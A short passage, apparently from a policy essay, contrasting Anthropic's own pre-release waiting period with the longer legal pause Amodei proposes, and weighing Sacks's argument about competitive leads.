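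The steps Anthropic takes alone are much smaller than those it wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted. A developer whose closest rival is a few months behind can delay for a few weeks and still keep its lead. Sacks's argument is convincing for delays of that length, but a company that stopped for the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would lose its lead long before the pause ended.
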